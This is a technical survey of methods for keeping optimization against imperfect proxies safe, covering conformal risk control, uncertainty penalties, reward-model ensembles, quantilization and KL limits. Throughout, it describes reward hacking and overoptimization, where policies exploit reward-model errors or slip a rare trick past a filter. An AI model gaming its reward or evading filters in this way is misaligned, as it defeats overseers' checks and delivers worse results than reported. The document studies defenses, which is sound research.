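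Both also assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv require the cases to be independent draws from a single distribution. Conformal risk control needs only exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases and the next case together would not change their joint probability. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states that any trained model involved in the loss must also stay fixed.

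### What happens with language models

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested three small open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions. They allowed 10% error among answered questions. (Despite the title, their method bounds selective risk with a binomial calculation, much as Geifman and El-Yaniv do.)

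With a single threshold, Qwen3-4B answered 84.9% of the questions and got 7.0% of those wrong on average. Its test error exceeded the budget in 11% of 500 random splits of the data, compared with the intended 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but a small set should make the bound more cautious. A more likely explanation is that the procedure tries 100 thresholds without correcting for the number tried. The test halves are also small, so their error rates are noisy.

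The single threshold did much worse when the mix of questions changed. Raising the share of hard questions from a third to a half pushed the error above budget in 47% of splits for Qwen and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions reduced both figures to zero. Difficulty was based on the model's own confidence score, which could have exaggerated the problem. But the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of splits when difficulty was based on another model's score.

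The full method certifies every group at once, and with the original mix neither model went over budget in any split. But it reduced the share of questions answered from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama.

A new prompt can also invalidate a threshold. When Salem and colleagues kept Qwen's threshold but asked the model to reason step by step, its error rate among answered questions rose to 20.3%, twice the allowed rate. Recalibrating the threshold on the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

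No threshold can make up for a poor confidence score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compares self-verification with two scores that take less compute. In self-verification, the model is prompted again to judge whether its own answer is correct, and the probability of "True" is the score. The other two scores come from the first pass and use the answer's log-probability, either in total or averaged over its tokens. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge and on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions.

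| Confidence score | ARC: AUROC | ARC: coverage at 10% error | TruthfulQA: AUROC | TruthfulQA: coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.555 | 0.9% | 0.593 | 0.4% |
| Total log-probability | 0.753 | 33.4% | 0.742 | 11.8% |
| Self-verification | 0.886 | 46.3% | 0.667 | 0.3% |

Self-verification was the best score on ARC-Challenge and almost useless for low-error answering on TruthfulQA. One plausible reason is that a model that has learned a misconception will affirm it again when asked to check, although the two question sets differ in other ways too. Other models did worse. TinyLlama-1.1B had an AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA, which means that its wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than its right ones. (The comparison with total log-probability isn't exact, because that method also chooses its own answers.)

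Declining can also save computation if the model stops before it finishes a long answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of Chow's rule at every token, stopping the model when the expected reward from continuing, as estimated by a small probe, falls below a fixed reward for abstaining. On OlympiadBench, a set of difficult mathematics problems, Phi-3 normally gets 16% right. When it abstained on 90% of attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the baseline methods.

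### Training the model to decline

Developers can also train the model itself to decline. TruthRL, for example, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Training then determines the model's coverage, which makes it tricky to compare this approach with a threshold. A model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy isn't necessarily better at abstaining than one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy, since the second might also reach 99% on its most confident 5%.

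Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, therefore adjust the threshold until both methods answer the same share c of questions. They then split the risk into parts:

risk = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) · D

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. A is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. In the earlier example, r₀ is 20%, A is zero and D is 152/400, or 38%, so the risk is 33.3% − 25.3% = 8%.

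Across three models and three sets of factual questions, D averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. TruthRL's lower risk came instead from A, which averaged 5.1 percentage points. Training had made the model better at answering questions, but it chose which ones to decline only about as well as the threshold did.

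Zhang and colleagues then trained the same models only for accuracy and added a threshold on a probe's score. At matched coverage, this method's risk was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's on average, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The average advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where the difference was 5.1 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by an average of 0.3 points. The stronger argument for the threshold is that it can produce any coverage without retraining, whereas changing TruthRL's reward for declining from −0.5 to 0.5 moved coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

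Training a model to recognize its limits can also change them. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or delegate it. After fine-tuning on only the labels "solve" and "delegate", the models retained an average of 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning on the same labels preserved essentially all of it. The labels describe the model before training, so Yang and colleagues had to test each trained model again to learn which questions it could still solve.

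### Why the guarantee lapses under selection

The guarantees above are for cases that arrive without regard to the model's scores. An optimizer instead picks cases because of their scores.

Suppose the earlier trick, which appears in one output in 1,000, also gets past the filter. A user who draws single outputs sees it 0.1% of the time, well within a 1% error budget. But the probability that a search over n outputs includes the trick at least once is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% at n = 10, 9.5% at n = 100, and 63% at n = 1,000.

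The search returns these outputs so often only because the trick that gets them past the filter also raises their proxy scores, which is likely when the filter and the proxy were trained on similar data. If bad outputs scored no better than others, best-of-1,000 would return one only about once in 1,000 searches.

To bring the 63% down to 1%, the filter could let through only about one bad output per 100,000. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 labeled outputs with no failures.

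The theorems remain true, but their assumption of exchangeability no longer holds, because the calibration set contains ordinary outputs while the search returns the top scorer out of 1,000. Reinforcement learning also breaks the assumption, by changing the policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), which concerns controllers for physical systems, notes that a threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next, because the new policy produces different trajectories.

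*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes the same difficulty in protein engineering. An engineer trains a model on measured proteins, then uses it to propose a new one that should be better than any of them. The choice of new protein depends on the training data, so the model's errors on earlier proteins are a poor guide to its error on the new one.

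### Calibrating on the optimizer's own outputs

Defenders of selective prediction can reply that the developer should calibrate on the optimizer's outputs. For best-of-n, each search then counts as one case. The developer runs the search on, say, 1,000 prompts, has people judge the 1,000 winning responses, and uses those judgments to set the threshold for declining. Future winners are exchangeable with these as long as the prompts come from the same source and n, the proxy and the base policy stay the same.

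At n = 1,000, this takes a million generated outputs but only 1,000 labels. The labels have to reflect the true objective, because the selected outputs are the ones whose proxy scores are most likely to be too high. The developer also has to run the search first in a setting where bad outputs do no harm.

In reinforcement learning, every update creates a new policy, so fresh labels soon go out of date. Fannjiang and colleagues instead reweight the old data. If an input is five times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, it counts five times as much. This works only if the right label for a given input stays the same and the old data include the kinds of inputs the optimizer now favors.

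Conformal policy control uses such weights to decide how far a policy may move. It starts from a policy whose risk is already acceptable and caps the ratio by which optimization may raise any output's probability. A developer might be tempted to estimate the risk of many candidate policies and deploy the most aggressive one that looks safe. Prinster and colleagues warn that this favors candidates whose risk the data happen to understate, which is the winner's curse again. Their method raises the cap from a low value and stops before

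w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ + w_max · B

exceeds α. Here L₁ to Lₙ are the losses on the calibration outputs, B is again the largest possible loss, and the weights, including w_max for the unseen next output, sum to one.

The last term limits which targets a calibration set can meet. If 1,000 calibration outputs have an average weight of 1 and the next output could have a weight of 100, w_max is 100/1,100, or 9%. A 5% target is then out of reach even if no calibration output failed. Best-of-1,000 sampling can make its top output 1,000 times as likely as it was, so by the same arithmetic, a 5% target would require about 19,000 calibration outputs with no failures.

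Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic problem modeled on biomolecular design, in which a small language model proposed sequences, some of them infeasible. The infeasible share quickly rose above 80% without control but stayed near the chosen limit with it. Limits above 60% led to slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because the optimizer wasted fewer attempts, but failure rates that high would be unacceptable in most safety-critical uses.

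The method also needs the exact probability of each output under every policy and a stable mix of prompts. Its theorem assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations. The guarantee again holds only on average. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the probability that a deployed policy's risk exceeds α, although its proof applies only as the number of rounds approaches infinity.

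Both methods assume a known safe policy to fall back on. Prinster and colleagues answer that any existing policy will work if the user sets α high enough, but the guarantee then allows failure up to that high level.

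## The view that the optimizer should mark down whatever the model is unsure of

A confidence threshold screens outputs without changing the score that the optimizer maximizes. Pessimism changes the score itself. Each candidate output y receives

r̂(y) − λ·u(y)

where r̂(y) is the value the model predicts, u(y) is an estimate of the model's uncertainty, and λ sets how much that uncertainty counts. At λ = 0 this is ordinary optimization. As λ grows, an unfamiliar output needs an ever higher predicted value to win. Nobody has to draw the boundary in advance, because the optimizer can still leave familiar ground wherever the predicted gain exceeds the penalty.

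### Why a lower bound protects the choice

Let r*(y) be the true value of an output, and suppose that the model's error never exceeds u(y) for any candidate. With λ = 1, the pessimistic score is then a lower bound on the true value. If w is the candidate with the highest pessimistic score and y is any other candidate,

r*(w) ≥ r̂(w) − u(w) ≥ r̂(y) − u(y) ≥ r*(y) − 2u(y)

The first inequality holds because the prediction for w is at most u(w) too high, the next because w won, and the last because the prediction for y is at most u(y) too low. So the winner is at most 2u(y) worse than y. If u is small for even one good output, the winner can't be much worse than that output, however large the model's errors on the others.

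Ordinary maximization has a weaker guarantee. The output it selects, w, can be worse than y by as much as u(y) + u(w), and u(w) may be very large because searching for high scores favors outputs that the model overrates.

Suppose a reward model predicts 7 for answer A, with an error of at most 1, and 9 for answer B, with an error of at most 4. An ordinary optimizer picks B, which has the higher prediction but may be worth only 5. A pessimistic optimizer compares the lowest possible values, 6 for A and 5 for B, and picks A.

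The bound has to hold for every candidate the optimizer can reach. If the stated margin for B were 1 instead of 4, B would score 8 and win again. A margin that is right for 99.9% of outputs doesn't help if the exceptions get the top pessimistic scores, because a large search will probably find one, as with the one-in-a-thousand trick.

Developers can't verify such a bound for a reward model, so practical methods rely on a looser premise. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states it explicitly: the expected error is at most some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. The premise fails wherever a model is confidently wrong, for example when all members of an ensemble make the same error.

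### Origins in robot control and design

Pessimism came to language models from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed record of past behavior. One approach is to learn a model of the environment from the record and train the policy in that model. Training then tends to favor actions that earn high reward only because the model predicts their consequences wrongly, and there are no new trials to correct the mistake.

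*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides all pairs of states and actions into known and unknown. A pair counts as known only if the predicted distribution of next states is guaranteed to be close to the true one. Any unknown pair sends the simulated robot permanently into a HALT state with a large negative reward.

The true distribution isn't available for comparison, so the practical detector uses an ensemble. Kidambi and colleagues train four models of the environment with different starting weights and different orderings of the data. The detector labels a state-action pair unknown if the largest distance between any two models' predictions for it exceeds a threshold.

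A policy's value in this pessimistic model is provably at most slightly higher than its real value. The size of the possible gap depends on the model's error on known pairs and on where episodes start. In simulated locomotion tasks, policies trained with the safeguard improved almost steadily, while those trained without it often got worse after a few hundred updates.

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) uses a gradual penalty instead of a halt. It subtracts λu(s, a) from the reward for taking action a in state s, where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the penalty's weight. If u is at least as large as the model's error at every state and action, the total reward in the penalized model is a lower bound on the real total. One wrong prediction can affect everything that follows, so λ must be large. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the paper's most general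 bound sets λ at 99. The implementation estimates u from the variance that the learned models predict, which is not guaranteed to be as large as the error.

A gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, while HALT ends the attempt. In Kidambi and colleagues' comparison on 12 standard datasets, MOPO scored higher on all four that involve a running "half-cheetah", and MOReL scored higher on all eight that involve a hopping or walking robot. This doesn't settle which approach is better, because the results are split, the scores came from separate papers, and the two methods differ in other ways.

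The textbook-style overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) now presents reward minus λ times uncertainty as the generic form of the penalized reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for use on physical robots.

Engineers who design proteins or materials from old measurements face a similar problem. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, build the pessimism into the predictor, so they need no separate uncertainty estimate. During training, they start from measured designs and take 50 steps in whatever direction raises the predicted value. They then train the model to predict lower values for the resulting designs. On its own, this could make the model underrate the measured designs too, so a second term in the training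 loss raises the predictions for those.

The final search also takes 50 steps, which keeps it within the region where the model has been trained to make conservative predictions. The method was best on four of seven design tasks. Its weakness is that it depends on how strongly the predictions are pushed down. Too weak a push may leave them too high, and too strong a push keeps the optimizer from ever leaving the measured designs.

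### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, applied pessimism to RLHF. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. They trained five proxies on the same data, varying only its order and the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score. In some experiments, they also flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

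They compared three ways of combining the five scores:

- the mean;
- the worst case, which is the lowest of the five scores;
- the variance-weighted rule, which is the mean minus λ times the variance of the five scores.

Suppose the five models give one response scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1, and all give another response a 4. The means are 5 and 4, so the mean rule picks the first response. The worst-case rule scores the first response 1, and the variance-weighted rule, with λ = 0.5 and a variance of 4, scores it 5 − 2 = 3. Both rules score the second response 4, so they pick it instead. But if all five models had given the first response a 6, all three rules would have picked it, even if it was worthless.

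In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples (8.4 nats), the gold score never fell with the worst-case or variance-weighted rule, but it did fall with the mean when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss in performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

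Coste and colleagues also tracked the disagreement within the ensemble. With noisy labels, training against the mean raised the variance about 2.5 times, so optimization moved toward outputs on which these models disagreed. The variance-weighted rule, with λ = 0.1, held the increase to about 20%. The better gold scores are stronger evidence than this smaller increase, which alone would prove little because an optimizer penalized for variance will keep it low whether or not the errors are small.

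### One formula behind the three rules

Coste and colleagues chose their rules by analogy with earlier work. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one principle. They treat the reward of an output as a random variable r with distribution p, such as the spread of scores in an ensemble. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a more pessimistic distribution Q but must pay β for each nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

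minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p) } = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

The adversary's best choice is to multiply the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescale, which shifts weight toward low rewards. When β is very large, the penalty for any change is so high that Q stays at p, and the formula gives the mean. When β is close to zero, the penalty nearly disappears, all the weight moves to the lowest reward, and the formula gives the worst case.

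The variance-weighted rule appears when p is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². In that case

E[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²))

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β leaves

μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, the rule keeps the first two terms of an infinite series and drops the later terms, which describe skewness and heavy tails.

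The dropped terms matter when β is small. For the response that scored 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1, the formula and its two-term version give

| β | Full formula | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.78 | 4.80 |
| 1 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | −15.00 |

At β = 0.1, the two-term version falls far below the lowest score any model gave. Hahami and colleagues note this problem but still recommend the two-term version as the default, because small ensembles estimate the dropped terms poorly. Even the variance has a typical relative error of about 71% when estimated from only five models.

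Hahami and colleagues also suggest setting β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy, which would leave no λ to tune. They acknowledge that the two coefficients do different jobs and needn't be equal. Coste and colleagues' experiments suggest that this default can penalize variance far too heavily. Their KL coefficient of 0.01 would imply λ = 50, whereas they used 0.1 in reinforcement learning and 0.5 for best-of-n. Hahami and colleagues, whose paper contains no experiments, suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for poorly calibrated variances.

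Probability theory alone doesn't require pessimism. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian derivation gives the same formula with the signs reversed, β log E[exp(r/β)], which raises the score of an uncertain output. Designers choose the pessimistic version because they expect the optimizer to exploit errors.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers with one reward model

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that ensembles of large reward models take a lot of memory and computation, and proposes a less demanding way to estimate uncertainty. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, need only one reward model and a small second network. In reinforcement learning, a technique called curiosity rewards an agent for reaching states that a predictor gets wrong. Their method, caution, penalizes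 such errors instead.

It works as follows:

1. Sample ordinary answers from the policy. Yu, Wu and Block used up to 5,000 training examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.
2. Run each answer through the first ten layers of the frozen reward model, and record the internal activations.
3. Train the second network, the predictor, to reproduce those activations from the same prompt and answer.
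4. For each new candidate, measure the squared distance between the predictor's output and the real activations. The distance should be small for typical answers and large for unfamiliar ones.
5. Put the reward scores and the distances on a common scale, subtract λ times the distance from the reward, and return the candidate with the highest result.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers at n = 512. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K. MATH-500 has harder math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers difficult tasks outside math.

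| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and then fell at larger n. Adding the penalty raised it to slightly above that peak. But the penalty alone did nearly as well, so the reward model contributed less than one percentage point.

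On BIG-Bench Hard, selecting answers by the reward model's score lowered accuracy from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% as n grew. An uninformative score would have left accuracy flat, so the highest scores were going mostly to wrong answers. Ignoring the reward model and returning the most familiar answer gave 22.1%, and adding the reward model's score back halved that. Pessimism relies on the predicted score being a useful guide wherever uncertainty is low. That was false for this reward model on these tasks, and the best λ removed the reward model from the decision.

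Part of the penalty's success may also come from formatting. GSM8K answers were supposed to end with a special marker followed by the number. In one published example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. Yu, Wu and Block say that on easier problems most answers contain the right number, and that the penalty helps by filtering out those in the wrong format. A simple format check could also filter out some of these answers, but they don't report how much of the gain would remain if one were used first.

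Accuracy also depended on which features the predictor learned to reproduce. When it was trained on the output of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's activations, accuracy at n = 512 never rose above 74.9%. Full-sized predictors had about half the reconstruction error of lightweight ones but gave lower final accuracy, apparently because they could also reproduce the activations for unfamiliar answers. The predictor's training loss is therefore a poor guide to how well the penalty will work.

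Yu, Wu and Block prove that caution works in a simplified setting where the reward model is right about some features of an answer and can be arbitrarily wrong about the rest. Ordinary best-of-n falls short of the best available answer by an amount that grows roughly with √(log n). With a suitable penalty, the expected shortfall stays below a fixed limit for every n. This is again the lower-bound argument, which requires λ to be large enough to outweigh the reward model's sensitivity to the misleading features. A developer without gold scores cannot directly measure that sensitivity.

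### Penalties inside reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the sampled answers, whereas best-of-n only has to identify the highest-scoring answer. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer.

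One overrated answer can distort the whole group. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8.0, and a long, repetitive one full of bold type scores 20.0. The 20.0 pulls the group's mean up to 9.0, so training discourages the good answer (advantage −0.15) and strongly encourages the bad one (+1.66).

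The reward model predicts quantiles for each answer, which are values the true reward should fall below with stated probabilities, and uses the median as the score. Conformal calibration on held-out data determines how wide an interval around the likely rewards must be to contain the true reward with, say, 90% probability. The wider the interval, the less the answer counts in the GRPO update. This method is related to pessimism but differs from it, because it reduces an uncertain answer's influence without lowering its score.

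Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking than standard GRPO on three preference datasets. But their coverage guarantee assumes exchangeability, which reinforcement learning breaks. The quantile training also uses only the original data, so it doesn't force the interval to widen on unfamiliar answers. The width may partly reflect how much the recorded rewards vary for familiar answers, which is not epistemic uncertainty.

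In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that KL penalties, ensembles and other uncertainty estimates also lower the value of answers the reward model can judge well. Their method, behavior-supported policy optimization, penalizes only what lies outside the reward model's training data. It gives the reward model a second output that predicts which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in that data. A token is unsupported if it has zero probability given the text before it.

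During training, the method assigns every unsupported token the lowest possible value and evaluates supported ones as usual. Dai and colleagues prove that, in the idealized version, the policy improves until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. As with MOReL, the result depends on which tokens count as supported. A language model's predicted probabilities are never exactly zero, so in practice a developer has to choose a cutoff.

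To test the dividing line, Dai and colleagues collected the answers that a policy produced during RLHF and paired each with an answer from the initial model. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of the pairs with supported answers and 58.10% of those with unsupported ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The reward model was clearly more reliable on supported answers, but it still got about a quarter of those pairs wrong, and this method does nothing to stop an optimizer from exploiting those errors.

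### The cost to good but unusual outputs

If every output were equally uncertain, subtracting the penalty would leave the ranking unchanged. Pessimism works by penalizing unusual outputs more than typical ones, and some unusual outputs are good. In the earlier example, answer B might really have been worth 9 or even 13, and the optimizer would still have chosen A. The guarantee allows for this, since the chosen output can be worse than the best one by up to twice the uncertainty about the best one.

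Most of these methods can wrongly penalize good results. Kidambi and colleagues point out that their detector can mark a state as unknown even when the model predicts it accurately, because it flags any state where accuracy isn't guaranteed. Coste and colleagues warn that the worst-case rule can reduce performance, because one low score is enough to mark down a good answer. Caution learns what is typical from the policy's own answers, so a correct solution to a problem the policy rarely solves may look unfamiliar. This matters most to developers who use optimization to find solutions better than the ones they already have.

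Tuning λ can reduce this drawback, but finding the best value requires some measure of the true objective, just as drawing an overoptimization curve does. Yu, Wu and Block found that penalty weights of 0.6 to 0.8 worked best on GSM8K, where a weight of 1 means using the penalty alone. But on MATH-500 the penalty alone did somewhat better than the combination they tested, and on BIG-Bench Hard it got twice as many answers right. So a weight tuned on one kind of task may be wrong for another.

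Some of the loss comes from the data and would remain under any algorithm. Kidambi and colleagues trained policies on two datasets of equal size, one recorded from a partly trained robot controller and the other from random movements. A simulated hopping robot scored 3,642 with the first dataset and 2,354 with the second, and a four-legged robot scored 3,663 and 1,001. They also prove that when the best policy depends on actions missing from the data, there are cases in which every method that learns only from that data must fall short. Developers can recover this part of the loss only by collecting data on those actions.

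## The view that optimization should be limited without knowing where the boundary lies

Pessimism requires an uncertainty estimate that is reliable for the outputs the optimizer favors, and developers can rarely confirm that it is. Without such an estimate, they can start from a policy whose behavior is already acceptable and limit how far optimization moves away from it. They don't need to know which outputs the proxy misjudges, because a policy that stays close enough to the original can't produce any kind of bad output much more often than the original did.

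This argument depends on how the developer measures closeness. Some measures support a guarantee under mild assumptions, but KL divergence, the usual measure for language models, requires much stronger ones.

### Sampling from the top fraction

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit called quantilization. A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a trusted distribution by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests that the trusted distribution could consist of actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates that distribution, and as q shrinks it approaches a maximizer.

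Let D(y) be the probability of output y under the trusted distribution, and Q(y) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding everything outside the top fraction and rescaling the rest multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/q, so Q(y) is never more than D(y)/q. If C(y) is the harm that the proxy overlooks, and C is never negative, then

E_Q[C] = Σ Q(y)·C(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(y)·C(y) = E_D[C]/q

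A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most ten times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, wherever that harm lies.

In the earlier example, a trick appears in one output in 1,000 and earns the top score, so best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time. A developer can approximate a 0.01-quantilizer by also drawing 1,000 outputs but picking at random among the ten with the highest scores. On average the sample contains one output with the trick, so the chance of returning it is about 10%. Picking among the top 100 lowers the chance to 1%. When the proxy's errors are harmless, however, the quantilizer does worse than best-of-1,000. In the earlier Gaussian example, the 0.01-quantilizer's output is worth about 1.9 on average, compared with 2.3 for best-of-1,000.

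Taylor also proved that no other rule gives a better guarantee, a result that Carey (2019) restates and extends in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* In the worst case, all the harm comes from the output whose probability rose by the largest factor. If that factor is capped at 1/q, raising the best-scoring outputs to the cap and dropping the others gives the highest proxy score, which is what a quantilizer does. The online essay *when to use quantilization* points out that maximizing a weighted mix of proxy score and familiarity does not limit harm in this way, because the maximizer still picks one action, whose hidden harm may be unlimited.

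A quantilizer's guarantee holds only if hidden effects are harmful or neutral. If half of the trusted outputs have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, the average hidden effect is zero, but a 0.5-quantilizer may select exactly the harmful half. Carey shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has any guarantee.

The bound also weakens over a series of decisions. A 0.5-quantilizer at most doubles the expected harm of one choice, but over 20 choices it can make some sequences about a million (2²⁰) times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm that computes the policy in a reasonable number of steps.

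Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. Each quantilizer learned to imitate only the top-scoring fraction of a set of human demonstrations. For a hopping robot, the proxy was how far the robot leaned forward, and an agent trained to maximize it fell over. The quantilizers had better true scores than the maximizers on all three tasks, but only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 on the hopping robot, clearly beat plain imitation. On a driving task and a pinball game, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The pinball game was the only task that met the guarantee's condition on hidden effects.

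A quantilizer is also bad at finding solutions that the trusted distribution almost never produces. To return a one-in-a-million solution reliably, it needs a q of about one in a million, and the guarantee then allows up to a million times the baseline harm.

### Stopping before the true reward can fall

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) calculate when to stop training. They study agents in small simulated worlds with a finite number of states and actions. For each state-action pair, they record how often a policy visits it, giving later visits less weight. These numbers make up the policy's occupancy measure, which is a point in a space with one dimension per pair. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction.

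The points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces. Training on the proxy moves the policy's point in the proxy's direction. Inside the solid, this also raises the true reward as long as the two rewards' directions are less than 90° apart. Eventually the point hits a face and has to slide along it. If the new direction is more than 90° from the true reward's, further training lowers the true reward while still raising the proxy. The same can happen at each later face, where the path turns again.

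Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, and the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy. The true reward could then be as much as φ + θ from the direction of movement, and it could fall if that sum exceeds 90°. The developer can work out φ, because the proxy's gain per unit of distance equals cos φ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. The sum exceeds 90° when cos φ is less than sin θ, so training should stop once

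proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ · (length of the proxy's reward vector)

For θ = 30°, this means stopping when the proxy rises less than half as fast, per unit of distance, as it did when unobstructed. If θ is right, the true reward can't fall before that point. For optimizers whose gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, the rule also picks the point on the training path with the best worst-case true reward.

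In simulations of 30,400 combinations of world, proxy and settings, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented all these declines, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. In the cases without a decline, true reward was highest at full optimization, so stopping early could only reduce it. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

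The rule needs a trustworthy value of θ, because if the true angle is larger than the value used, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. Readers of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post that summarizes the paper, objected that when a proxy fails, it is usually close to the goal in ordinary situations but breaks down completely in unfamiliar ones. One of the researchers replied that the angle gives common and rare situations equal weight, so two rewards that seem close on ordinary behavior may have a large angle between them. That answers the mathematical objection, but it also means that a developer who estimates θ from ordinary behavior may get a value that is much too small.

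### How a tiny KL budget can permit an enormous error

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, even an extremely small KL budget allows the proxy score to rise without limit while the true value hardly changes.

Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus an error, and that under the base policy the error exceeds t with probability t⁻³ for every t of at least 1. Errors above 10,000 then have a probability of 10⁻¹². Now change the policy so that they occur 0.1% of the time, and scale down the other probabilities slightly to make room. The mean error rises by more than 10, because one output in a thousand now has an error above 10,000. The KL divergence is

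0.001 · log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · log(0.999/(1 − 10⁻¹²)) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats

Moving further into the tail takes even less KL divergence. Putting a probability of one in 100,000 on errors above a million also raises the mean by more than 10, but takes only 0.0003 nats. Continuing this way, an optimizer can raise the mean by any amount with arbitrarily little KL divergence. With a lighter tail, in which the error exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, the original shift would take about 10 nats, 500 times as much as it takes with the heavier tail.

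Nearly all of this gain is error if the true value is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that the mean of a light-tailed quantity can move only slightly under a small KL budget.

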